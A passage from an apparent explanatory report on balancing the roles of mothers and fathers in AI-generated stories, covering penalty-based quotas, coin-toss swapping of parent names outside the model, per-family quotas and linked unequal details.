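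This is the closest trial to a quota for stories, but it measured whether women and men appeared, not what roles they had. The program that assigned *h* checked only names, titles and pronouns in the first two sentences, so it could not detect whether the lawyer later cooked at home. The same penalty could target roles if *h* were 1 when the mother looks after the children and −1 when the father does. That would require a program that reliably recognises childcare in a story, and the family word list in Muthukumarana and colleagues' experiment was a poor indicator even of domestic themes.

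Random swapping avoids that problem. Software could toss a coin for each finished story and, on heads, swap the mother's and father's names and pronouns throughout. On average, the mother would then be the parent at home in 50% of stories, whatever the share was before, because half of the stories with a mother at home would become stories with a father at home, and vice versa. The software wouldn't need to count or discard stories, but it would have to leave pregnancies and any roles the user specified unchanged. The coin toss should happen outside the model, since *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models fail to follow requested demographic distributions when they do the sampling.

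A quota needs a target, such as an even split or the division of work in a particular country, and a group of stories to apply to. If a company balanced its stories only across all users, about one family in nine would still find at least eight of its first ten stories dividing the work the same way. Applying the quota to each family separately would prevent this, but the company would have to keep a record of what each family had received.

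Balancing one detail can leave others unequal. For example, half the stories might show a father at home, but those fathers might all be between jobs, while the mothers at home chose to be there. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses such linked details in generated profiles. It proposes removing selected sources of inequality and keeping those the developer considers acceptable, so the developer would still have to decide which differences between mothers and fathers belong in a story.
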